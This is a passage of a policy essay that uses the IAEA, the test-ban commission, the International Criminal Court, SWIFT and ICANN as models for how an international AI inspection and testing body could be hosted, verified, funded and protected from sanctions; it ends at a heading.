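If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors find 548, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing two kilograms. The method depends on access because inspectors have to measure the closing stock.

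The IAEA's statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", but only within what a safeguards agreement covers, and India won a further restriction during the drafting. In most countries, routine inspections cover agreed points in declared plants. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives them wider access, including to some undeclared places, in states that choose to sign it.

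The drafters also let a state ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Thailand proposed the clause, apparently at American prompting, and Fischer reports that some delegates thought it naive to expect a government to volunteer for inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT. An AI treaty could include a similar clause so that states could accept stronger inspections later without renegotiating it.

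The Soviet Union proposed the route to the Security Council. Fischer points out that this allowed Moscow to use its veto, which an earlier American plan for controlling atomic energy had tried to prevent. The countries with the most advanced nuclear technology hold near-permanent seats on the Board. This gave them a reason to join, but it means the states with the most to inspect help decide how the agency treats everyone else.

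### North Korea

North Korea accepted inspections in 1992. The inspectors' samples soon contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had produced, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that might hold nuclear waste. The agency asked to visit them. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on April 1 and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

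A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production and let inspectors stay to check the freeze. When the deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Board reported the country to the Council again in February 2003, but China opposed action and the Council did nothing. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb. Inspectors returned in 2007 to check another freeze, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and they have not been back since.

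In 1992 the agency's inspectors detected within months that North Korea's declaration was false. But the agency could not compel North Korea to open two sites to inspection, and the Security Council could agree on little in response to the refusal. In 2003 China blocked action without casting a veto, because the other members knew that it could. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

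None of this was Austria's doing, and the agency would have been just as helpless in Geneva.

### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Much of the case concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The Board put off reporting the breach to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

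The agency estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not measured that stock since. They were still shut out of the bombed sites in November 2026, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half and that no technical obstacle prevented a visit.

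Iran says it cannot admit inspectors while other countries threaten to bomb the places they would visit. Its nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September, Iran called routine inspections in such conditions "irrational", according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). In November, it told the agency that even talks about inspections could not proceed under public threats from the American president, Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported. It still promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

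Iran also accuses the agency of taking sides. In June 2025 Iranian officials said Director General Rafael Grossi's critical report had given the attackers a pretext, and they later complained that he had not condemned the attacks. At the Board's November 2026 meeting, Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the interruption would blame the victim instead of the aggressor, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

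The charge is weak as a criticism of the inspectors' findings. The Board had asked for the report seven months before the war, and a few days into the war Grossi said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a weapon, which did not help the governments attacking it. The charge is stronger against the Board, whose members vote as governments and include close allies of the attackers. An AI inspectorate could reduce this problem by publishing its technical findings before its member states vote on how to respond.

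Iran's fear of attack is harder to dismiss, because a state that tells inspectors where it keeps its uranium also helps anyone who wants to bomb it if the information leaks. Governments might have the same worry about declaring their largest data centres. Confidentiality rules in Vienna would help only a little, since satellites can find many of these sites anyway.

When the Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal, it included an unusual provision that let any participant in the deal start a 30-day countdown to their return. Because the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a permanent member could use its veto to restore them but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which regard the move as invalid.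 Iran has not reopened the bombed sites. The founders of an AI body could copy this provision, but every permanent member would have to consent or at least abstain when the Council adopted it.

### The test-ban commission

The test-ban commission (CTBTO), Austria's other model for an AI centre, shows how much a body in Vienna can build before its treaty is in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force have not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

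The commission has a separate legal basis, a resolution by which the treaty's signatory states created it on November 19, 1996, less than three months after the General Assembly adopted the treaty. Paragraph 7 of the rules attached to that resolution gives the commission "standing as an international organization", authority to make agreements, and any other legal capacity it needs for its work. Austria's obligations as host did not have to wait for the treaty either. Negotiators had already decided to put them into a draft host agreement, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Informe del Colaborador de la Presidencia* (1996), published eleven days before the treaty's adoption.

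When complete, the monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that the commission had certified 307 of these 337 facilities, or 91 percent, by November 2025. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. They all send their data to Vienna.

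The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it has kept building its part of the network. In October 2026 the commission certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, the last one the United States had committed to provide, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). A government may therefore be willing to supply data to an organisation whose treaty its legislature will not approve.

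That willingness has limits. The countries that host the stations own and operate them, so they can switch them off. In August 2019 several Russian stations stopped sending data shortly after a deadly explosion at a missile-testing site. The commission also depends on contributions that some states pay late. In August 2026 the EU urged them to settle their arrears and expressed concern about a budget frozen in cash terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

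The commission is holding practice inspections until it gains the right to conduct real ones, and Namibia has agreed to host a full-scale exercise in late 2026. An AI body founded in the same way could train its inspectors while governments ratified its treaty, but it could not yet send them into a data centre without the owner's consent.

### What inspectors of AI would need to see

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is much easier to copy and hide than uranium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the large number of users, and how quickly software with both civilian and military uses spreads into other systems.

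The IAEA's system of accounting for nuclear material would not work for AI models themselves. Inspectors can detect missing uranium because material that leaves a plant is no longer there to be counted. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would reveal neither the theft nor the copy, which can fit on a few hard drives.

The usual reply is to count the hardware. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and each chip can have a serial number. When a chip leaves a data centre, there is one fewer there, so the IAEA's accounting equation works for chips.

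Yonadav Shavit developed this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep an account of each large training run. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the account. Authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

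Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 1 percent chance of being one of the thousand. If they pick 300, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. This assumes that the owner cannot falsify the chips' records, which engineers would have to make very difficult.

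Counting chips works best for large training runs. It is much less useful for a finished model, which can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and it will become less useful if developers learn to train dangerous models with less hardware. It also cannot replace tests of what a model can do.

An AI inspectorate would therefore need access to registered data centres, to randomly chosen chips and their records, and to chipmakers' sales figures. It would also need access to unregistered buildings when the figures were inconsistent, which North Korea refused to give the IAEA in a similar situation in 1993. Most of the largest data centres are in the United States and China, so both governments would have to agree to admit inspectors. If either later shut them out, it could veto the Security Council's response.

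## The International Criminal Court and SWIFT: pressure through suppliers, banks and data centres

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague may become unable to pay its staff, even though its host, the Netherlands, strongly supports it. The IAEA has always been able to pay its staff in Vienna, although Austria could not get the agency's inspectors into North Korea. The ICC prosecutes individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and has 125 member states. The United States is not a member, and in October 2026 it sanctioned the whole court. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, has faced demands from both the US government and the European authorities that govern it.

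### What the Netherlands promised the court

The Rome Statute of 1998, the court's founding treaty, seats the court in The Hague and gives it international legal personality. The court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, which took effect in March 2008, protects its premises, archives and property much as Austria's agreement protects the IAEA's. It also gives the judges and the prosecutor the status of senior diplomats. The Netherlands must admit witnesses and defence lawyers, and help the court obtain services such as electricity and telecommunications on fair terms.

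These promises bind only the Netherlands. They do not require a Dutch bank or an American software company to keep the court as a customer, and the United States does not owe the court the duties it owes the UN as its host.

### How the sanctions work

President Trump signed Executive Order 14203 on February 6, 2025, under a 1977 law that lets a president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) carries out the order. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* describe the emergency as any effort by the court to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute "protected persons". The order defines protected persons as Americans and citizens of allied countries, such as Israel, that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

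The government can list foreigners who take part directly in such an effort, or who give material support to someone already on the list. Anyone in the United States who holds a listed person's assets must freeze them. "US persons" may not provide a listed person with money, goods or services. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies formed under American law, and anyone on American soil. Listed people and their close relatives cannot enter the country.

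OFAC grants exceptions through licences. The first licences, issued in June 2025, allowed some legal services and emergency medical care, according to OFAC's *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2025).

A Dutch or French bank is not a US person, but it usually clears dollar payments through a bank in New York. Sending a forbidden payment that way is an offence because it causes the American bank to break the law. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty to moving money for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients in breach of US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The United States can also put a foreign company on its sanctions list for helping someone already on it, which would cut the company off from dollars. A judge's current account earns a bank very little, so closing it is the cautious choice even where the rules allow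 it to stay open.

### Thirteen officials, then the court itself

The first Trump administration sanctioned the court's previous prosecutor and one of her colleagues in 2020. President Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021, but the second Trump administration has gone much further than the first.

| Date | Added to the list | Court officials listed so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 1 |
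| June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 9 |
| December 2025 | Two appeals judges | 11 |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior prosecutor | 13 |
| October 2026 | The court as an institution | 13 |

Nine of the court's 18 judges were on the US sanctions list by August 2026, according to the court's count, reported in ABC57's *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor*.

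The United States has also sanctioned people and groups outside the court, including three Palestinian human rights groups and Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. Special rapporteurs have the immunity of UN experts on missions, but this did not prevent the sanctions against Albanese. Members of the UN's AI panel very probably have the same immunity, and it might not protect them from sanctions either.

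On July 13, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court. Only its member states can dissolve it, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) pointed out. But according to the Zoryan Institute, a human rights research centre, the State Department was considering calling on members to withdraw and pressuring those that benefit from American military protection.

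The United States imposed sanctions on the court itself on October 9 and issued four licences the same day. One allows the transactions needed to keep the court operating for 180 days, until April 7, 2027, and the others cover information technology, pensions and detainees, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The State Department said the 180 days would give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The licences reduce the sanctions' immediate effect but increase American leverage, because Washington can extend or withdraw them depending on what the members offer.

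The American government argues that the court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined it, but the Rome Statute lets the court prosecute anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court has used this rule to investigate American forces in Afghanistan. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. DW reported that Rubio also considers the court a threat to Americans who enforce Trump's immigration policies or attack suspected drug boats. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said in October, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026).

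The court called the sanctions an assault on the principle "that no one stands above the law". It also accused the United States of "intimidating those who work for or cooperate with the court", UN News reported in *‘Serious blow’: Guterres condemns new US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). The EU added that the court acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to investigate properly, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026).

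Countries routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their soil. American officials object when those countries hand that power to an international court that the United States does not help to run. They could object in the same way if an AI body's member states let it penalise American developers for selling unsafe models in their markets. A body that only published test results would give them less to object to, although the United States sanctioned the UN rapporteur Francesca Albanese, who had no power to penalise anyone.

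Three of the sanctioned judges are suing in American courts to overturn their listings and the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates who worked with the prosecutor's office, because the order probably violated their freedom of speech. The ruling did not protect the court's foreign staff.

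### Email, credit cards and software

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection".

Both accounts can be true, since the prosecutor could lose his mailbox while his colleagues kept theirs. It is unclear who made the decision, and Microsoft declined at the time to explain exactly how the disconnection came about. The company may have shut Khan out of his email on its own, or the court may have removed its own prosecutor because it feared the sanctions would disrupt everyone else's service.

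The sanctions have disrupted the judges' ordinary purchases. Nicolas Guillou of France told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. Kimberly Prost of Canada lost her credit cards, and e-books she had bought disappeared from her device. Visa and Mastercard are American companies, so a judge's card may stop working even if a European bank issued it and the account is in euros. People might put up with this to try war criminals, but an engineer with offers from several AI companies may not do so to test models.

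The court has been reducing its exposure to sanctions. In September 2025 it paid its staff their salaries for the rest of the year. That autumn it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. A body under sanctions can keep running and repairing its own copy of open-source software after a supplier leaves.

Changing office software solves only part of the problem. One court official estimated that at the start of 2025 more than 90 percent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies, according to the Asser Institute's interview *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the institute in The Hague, said in the interview that the court had since reduced its reliance but that ending it completely would be nearly impossible. He expected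 that companies in Europe and elsewhere were already looking for ways out, despite the licences.

### The EU's blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, is a possible defence. It prohibits people and companies in the EU from complying with the foreign sanctions laws listed in its annex, and lets those who suffer losses from such sanctions claim damages. According to Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), the statute has rarely been used, and EU countries have applied it in different ways. Al-Haq has an interest in the matter because it is one of the three Palestinian groups that the United States later sanctioned.

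Executive Order 14203 is not in the annex. The European Commission could add it without a vote in favour from the Council or the European Parliament (Duval, 2026, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*), although either can object.

The statute's record is discouraging. The Commission updated it in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, but large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. When the bank sued, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute binds companies even if no American authority has given them a specific order. But it told the German judges to consider whether keeping the contracts would cost the company disproportionately. Companies with a lot of American business can use that argument, and they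 are also the most likely to want to withdraw.

Duval thinks the statute would work better for the court than it did for trade with Iran, because firms that supply The Hague with catering or electricity have far less to lose in the United States. Sexton doubts that it would work as intended, since most companies would rather pay an EU fine than risk losing access to the American financial system. They largely have different suppliers in mind. The statute might well keep caterers and electricity companies serving the court, but it is much less likely to stop a bank from withdrawing, and it cannot compel a company in Seattle to provide services.

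The European Commission has not decided to use the EU's blocking statute. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that companies and campaign groups faced a "lack of clarity" (Faggionato, *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*, 2026). In November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). In early December Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, pointed to a recent notice on EU companies continuing to serve the court and said there was still room for diplomacy, but would not say whether the Commission would activate the statute (Anadolu Agency, *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*).

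Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to act before the American licence expires. The deadline may be earlier, because the Commission's 2018 update, adopted on June 6, took effect only on August 7, after the period for objections. At the same pace, the Commission would have to act by early February 2027 for the protection to be in force on April 7. Companies deciding now whether to renew a contract with the court do not have that protection.

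### American subpoenas for SWIFT's data

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative under Belgian law with its headquarters in La Hulpe, near Brussels. Banks founded it in 1973 and still own it. It carries the standard messages in which one bank tells another to make a payment, but does not move the money itself. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories use it. The messages contain names, account numbers and amounts, which makes them valuable to investigators.

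In 2001 SWIFT had two operating centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. Each kept a copy of every message for 124 days so that one could take over if the other failed. As a result, even a payment from Madrid to Milan left a record in the United States.

After the attacks of September 11, the US Treasury began sending SWIFT administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval. SWIFT complied because the data were on American soil, but it negotiated conditions. The Treasury could search the data only in terrorism investigations, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT, which has its seat in Belgium, had broken Belgian data protection law by complying with the subpoenas.

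SWIFT responded by setting up a new centre in Switzerland and splitting its traffic into two zones. From the beginning of 2010, it kept messages between European banks in Europe and no longer copied them to Virginia, so the Treasury needed European cooperation to obtain them.

The EU signed an interim agreement with the United States, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A revised agreement took effect that August. Under it, the US Treasury sends a request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. SWIFT has to hand over the data only after Europol confirms that the request explains why the data are necessary and is as narrow as possible. The Treasury can search the data only when it has reason to suspect a link to terrorism, and it may not mine them for patterns. An EU official stationed in Washington can question searches and block them.

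Europeans won these limits only after SWIFT had moved the data. The limits are real but weaker in practice than on paper. When Europol's data protection supervisors inspected the first requests, they found the wording too abstract to show whether the Treasury needed all the data it requested. Europol also receives leads from the programme, so it has a reason to approve requests. An agreement on lawful access also does not prevent spying. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency had targeted SWIFT. Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission kept it in place.

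### Orders to cut off Iranian and Russian banks

European governments have also used SWIFT for their own purposes. In March 2012 the EU prohibited companies from providing financial messaging to Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them within days. American politicians had been pressing for this, and a Senate committee had backed a bill threatening sanctions on SWIFT. But the binding order came from the EU, whose law applies at SWIFT's seat. SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal.

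After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from March 12, 2022. The EU initially left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European countries used them to pay for Russian oil and gas, but it added Sberbank in June. SWIFT describes itself as neutral, but it had no say in which banks were disconnected. As a Belgian cooperative, it has no immunity from EU law, and its Russian members could not block the regulation by voting.

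SWIFT's home authorities have had less success in protecting its users. The EU, like the United States, could get a bank disconnected, but it could not keep one connected when the United States objected. In November 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. The EU had not ordered this, and its newly updated blocking statute forbade companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT said the suspension was necessary for the stability of the financial system, and the European Commission called it regrettable.

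These episodes gave other governments a reason to build alternatives. Russia's central bank started its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians first discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT, and China launched a cross-border payment system the following year. Neither has replaced SWIFT. An AI body would be easier to replace, since countries that distrusted it could set up a rival laboratory with its own tests. The two bodies would then produce incompatible results.

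### One lead overseer and a group of central banks

A failure at SWIFT could disrupt payments in every major economy, so many central banks want to check its security. If each inspected SWIFT separately, the company would face duplicate audits and conflicting demands. To avoid this, the central banks of the G10, a group of large, mostly Western economies, agreed on a shared arrangement in 1998.

The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of SWIFT because the company has its seat in Belgium. The bank's staff follow SWIFT's work daily, review internal documents and interview managers. They share their findings with the other G10 central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan, and the group agrees on what to ask of the company. Bilateral agreements between the Belgian bank and each of the others govern the exchange of confidential information.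 In 2012 the group added a wider forum so that central banks from other countries, such as China, India and South Africa, could take part in discussions.

The group set five expectations for SWIFT on how it identifies risks, secures information, keeps its systems reliable, plans new technology and communicates with users. The group has traditionally relied on persuasion rather than fines. SWIFT has good reason to comply, because the group's central banks also oversee many of the banks that own it.

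An AI testing body could be supervised under the same model. One member's authority would inspect its security in detail and share the results with the others, so that thirty governments would not each need to send auditors into a building that holds model weights. The others would have to trust the lead inspector, who would normally come from the host state. They could reduce that dependence by rotating the lead or sending a few of their own staff on every inspection, though more inspectors would mean more people who could leak secrets.

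But even when supervisors share oversight of a company, as they do with SWIFT, courts and governments can still give it orders under other laws. The G10 central banks knew about the American subpoenas years before the public did. They concluded that the subpoenas fell outside their role, which was financial stability, and did not alert the privacy authorities. They also could not have stopped the EU's orders to disconnect banks.

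### Model data on rented servers

A testing body could rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the three largest cloud companies, instead of building its own data centre. Renting would be faster and might be the only affordable way to run the largest models at first. But the body could then face a demand for its data, as SWIFT did, or lose service, as the ICC fears it will.

Moving data to Europe, as SWIFT did, would not be enough to protect an oversight body that used an American provider. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control when they receive a valid US order, even if the servers are abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without France's agreement. A European or Asian provider would reduce this risk, but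 its home government may have similar powers, and the provider may still depend on American software or sell services in the United States.

A body inside the UN could invoke the 1946 convention against an American order, but the ICC cannot, and neither could a new treaty organisation that the United States had not joined.

Encryption protects stored files well if the body keeps the keys itself, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled data. Running a model is harder to protect, since the chips have to work on readable weights. Some newer processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, but the body must then trust the chip's firmware and its maker, which is usually American. A company may reasonably refuse to let its most valuable weights leave its own building and offer inspectors supervised access there. The body would then hold less that could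 be seized, but it would have to rely on the company to show it the right model.

None of this helps if the provider closes the account. The body could keep a copy of its data elsewhere, which is fairly easy even for large models. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer lasts about 13 minutes:

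8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

Finding enough chips to run that copy could take months, so the body would need a reserve of computing power under another government's jurisdiction, or at least a contract for it.

The American sanctions suggest how fast such a move would have to be. The court had 180 days. A licence published by OFAC (2025) gave suppliers until August 8, 2025, 30 days after the United States listed Albanese, to end their dealings with her. OFAC's *General License No. 10* (2025) also gave 30 days to those who dealt with the three Palestinian groups, and allowed them to pay the groups only into blocked accounts. A longer notice period in the supplier's contract would not help, because an American company cannot honour a contract that sanctions forbid. A testing body that used American suppliers should therefore be able to move its essential work, including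 payroll, within a month, and should practise doing so before anyone threatens it.

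## ICANN in California and AFRINIC in Mauritius: Internet bodies under company law

Like SWIFT, the bodies that hand out the Internet's names and numbers are companies doing a worldwide job under one state's law. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is in California, and AFRINIC, the African Network Information Centre, is a non-profit company in Mauritius, and neither has immunity. AFRINIC has come much closer to ruin than ICANN, although its host is an island country of about 1.3 million people and ICANN's is the most powerful state in the world.

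### Why ICANN is in California

ICANN coordinates the root zone, the master list of which servers hold the names under each top-level domain, such as .fr. It also allocates large blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the network, to five regional registries, which pass them on to Internet providers. In the 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, did this work with a few colleagues under US government contracts. The Clinton administration wanted a private body to take over, and in a June 1998 policy paper it called for a non-profit corporation based in the United States. Postel's office was near Los Angeles, so the founders incorporated ICANN in California that September.

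ICANN has power over domain name companies through its contracts with them. These set requirements for the registries that run domains such as .org and for the registrars that sell names to the public, and ICANN can end a contract if a company breaks the rules. It has no police force or treaty to back its authority. Network operators everywhere use its root zone, the list of top-level domains, because the Internet works best when everyone uses the same list, but they could switch to another if they stopped trusting this one.

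### The Commerce Department's contract

The US Department of Commerce had final approval over changes to the root zone. If Kenya wanted to change the servers for .ke, the request went to ICANN, which checked it. The department then authorised the change, and an American company, Verisign, edited the root zone file. ICANN checked requests under a contract with the department, which paid it nothing but could give the contract to another organisation.

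Officials rarely used this position openly. In August 2005 a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new domain for pornography, after thousands of people had complained to the department. ICANN later rejected the domain and approved it only in 2011, after an independent panel found that the rejection had broken ICANN's own rules. Governments that already disliked the arrangement could cite the case as evidence of American control.

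At a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005, Brazil, China, Iran and others pressed for an intergovernmental body to take over, and the EU wanted a larger role for governments. The United States refused. The summit created an annual forum for discussion and left ICANN's position unchanged. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance revived the argument, and the heads of ICANN and the regional registries called for ICANN to become more global. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation replaced it.

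Republican politicians objected that the United States was giving away the Internet. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas denied their request on September 30, 2016, and the contract expired that night.

New accountability rules replaced it. Five groups now form an "Empowered Community", representing the address registries, the managers of country domains, the organisations concerned with other domains, individual users and governments. They can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove directors. At least four groups must agree to dismiss the whole board. Anyone harmed by a breach of the bylaws can take ICANN to an independent panel, whose decisions are binding.

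These rules are stronger than those of most private bodies, but they depend on California's law and courts. The Empowered Community has legal personality as a Californian association so that it can sue ICANN if the board ignores it. The designers of the transfer removed one American authority from ICANN's affairs but made American courts the final guarantee of everyone else's rights. A founder of an AI testing body would face the same choice, because members of a private foundation can enforce its charter only if a court will hear them.

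### Sanctions and a claim on Iran's domain

US sanctions bind ICANN directly because it is an American company, whereas they reached the International Criminal Court through its suppliers. For years, under its terms for registrars, ICANN had no obligation to seek a Treasury licence for an applicant under sanctions, so an otherwise qualified company in Iran could be held up because ICANN had not applied for one.

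Private plaintiffs have tried to seize whole countries' internet domains through American courts. Victims of terrorist attacks and their families had won judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars against Iran, Syria and North Korea, which did not pay. In 2014 the plaintiffs demanded that ICANN hand over the three countries' domains, including Iran's .ir. A judge refused, ruling that a country domain was not the kind of property that creditors can seize.

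On August 2, 2016, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the result in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* for a different reason. It assumed, without deciding, that creditors could seize a country domain. But the law let the court protect people unconnected to the debt, and a seizure would have harmed everyone who used an .ir name and could have led other countries to abandon ICANN's root zone for one of their own. The American government had supported ICANN in the case.

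The ruling protected Iranian users well, but it gave ICANN less protection than immunity would have. ICANN had to litigate for two years over a claim that the UN could have had dismissed at once. The judges also did not decide whether a domain is property, and they applied a statute that Congress can amend.

### The working group on jurisdiction

The 2016 transfer left such questions for a second round of talks. A working group of volunteers from companies, governments and campaign groups discussed them for two years and delivered ICANN's *Jurisdiction Sub-Group Final Report and Recommendations* (2018).

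Its members considered four broad options:

- Moving ICANN to another country. This would have meant rebuilding the accountability rules, which were less than a year old and depended on Californian law. The chairs of the wider process ruled it out in 2017.
- Full immunity in the United States. Opponents objected that nobody could then enforce ICANN's bylaws in court.
- Partial immunity, covering decisions about the root zone while leaving ICANN answerable for contracts, employment and breaches of its own rules. An American president can grant immunities to an organisation by executive order. In 1977 President Carter did so for a fertiliser research centre in Alabama that had started as an ordinary non-profit corporation. But a later president can withdraw what an earlier one has granted.
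- Staying under American law and reducing the harm through licences and contracts.

The group chose the last option. ICANN's *Work Stream 2* divides the group's recommendations into one set on sanctions and another on the law and courts that govern ICANN's agreements. On sanctions, the group wanted ICANN to apply for a licence whenever the other party is otherwise qualified, according to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 2*. The group also asked ICANN to look into a general licence, which would cover whole classes of transactions, so that Iranian and Cuban companies would not each have to wait for their own.

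The group compared five approaches to the governing law of registry contracts: continue to leave it unspecified, apply Californian law to every contract, apply Californian law only to some clauses, negotiate the law for each contract separately, or offer a menu of laws from different regions. It preferred the menu, which might let a registry in Senegal choose a law closer to its own and avoid arbitration in Los Angeles. This helps in ordinary commercial disputes, but ICANN must still obey orders from American courts and the Treasury, regardless of its contracts.

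Brazil dissented for that reason. In *Jurisdiction Subgroup. Draft Report. Statement of Brazil*, Thiago (2017), a Brazilian official, submitted the government's objections for inclusion in the draft. According to Digital Watch's *Jurisdiction issues in focus at ICANN60*, Brazil supported the recommendations but considered them incomplete, and it accepted that ICANN would stay in California. It wanted ICANN's core functions protected from American authorities so that other governments could take part on an equal footing.

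One participant, quoted in Domain Mondo's *News Review Brazil opposes draft report* (2017), dismissed the dissenters as "a small minority" trying "to turn the clock back to 1997". That was unfair to Brazil, which was not asking to move ICANN or to put governments in charge. Partial immunity deserved more study than it got, although the group had no power to grant it and the Trump administration was unlikely to do so. The final report suggested another process for the remaining concerns.

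### California and the sale of .ORG

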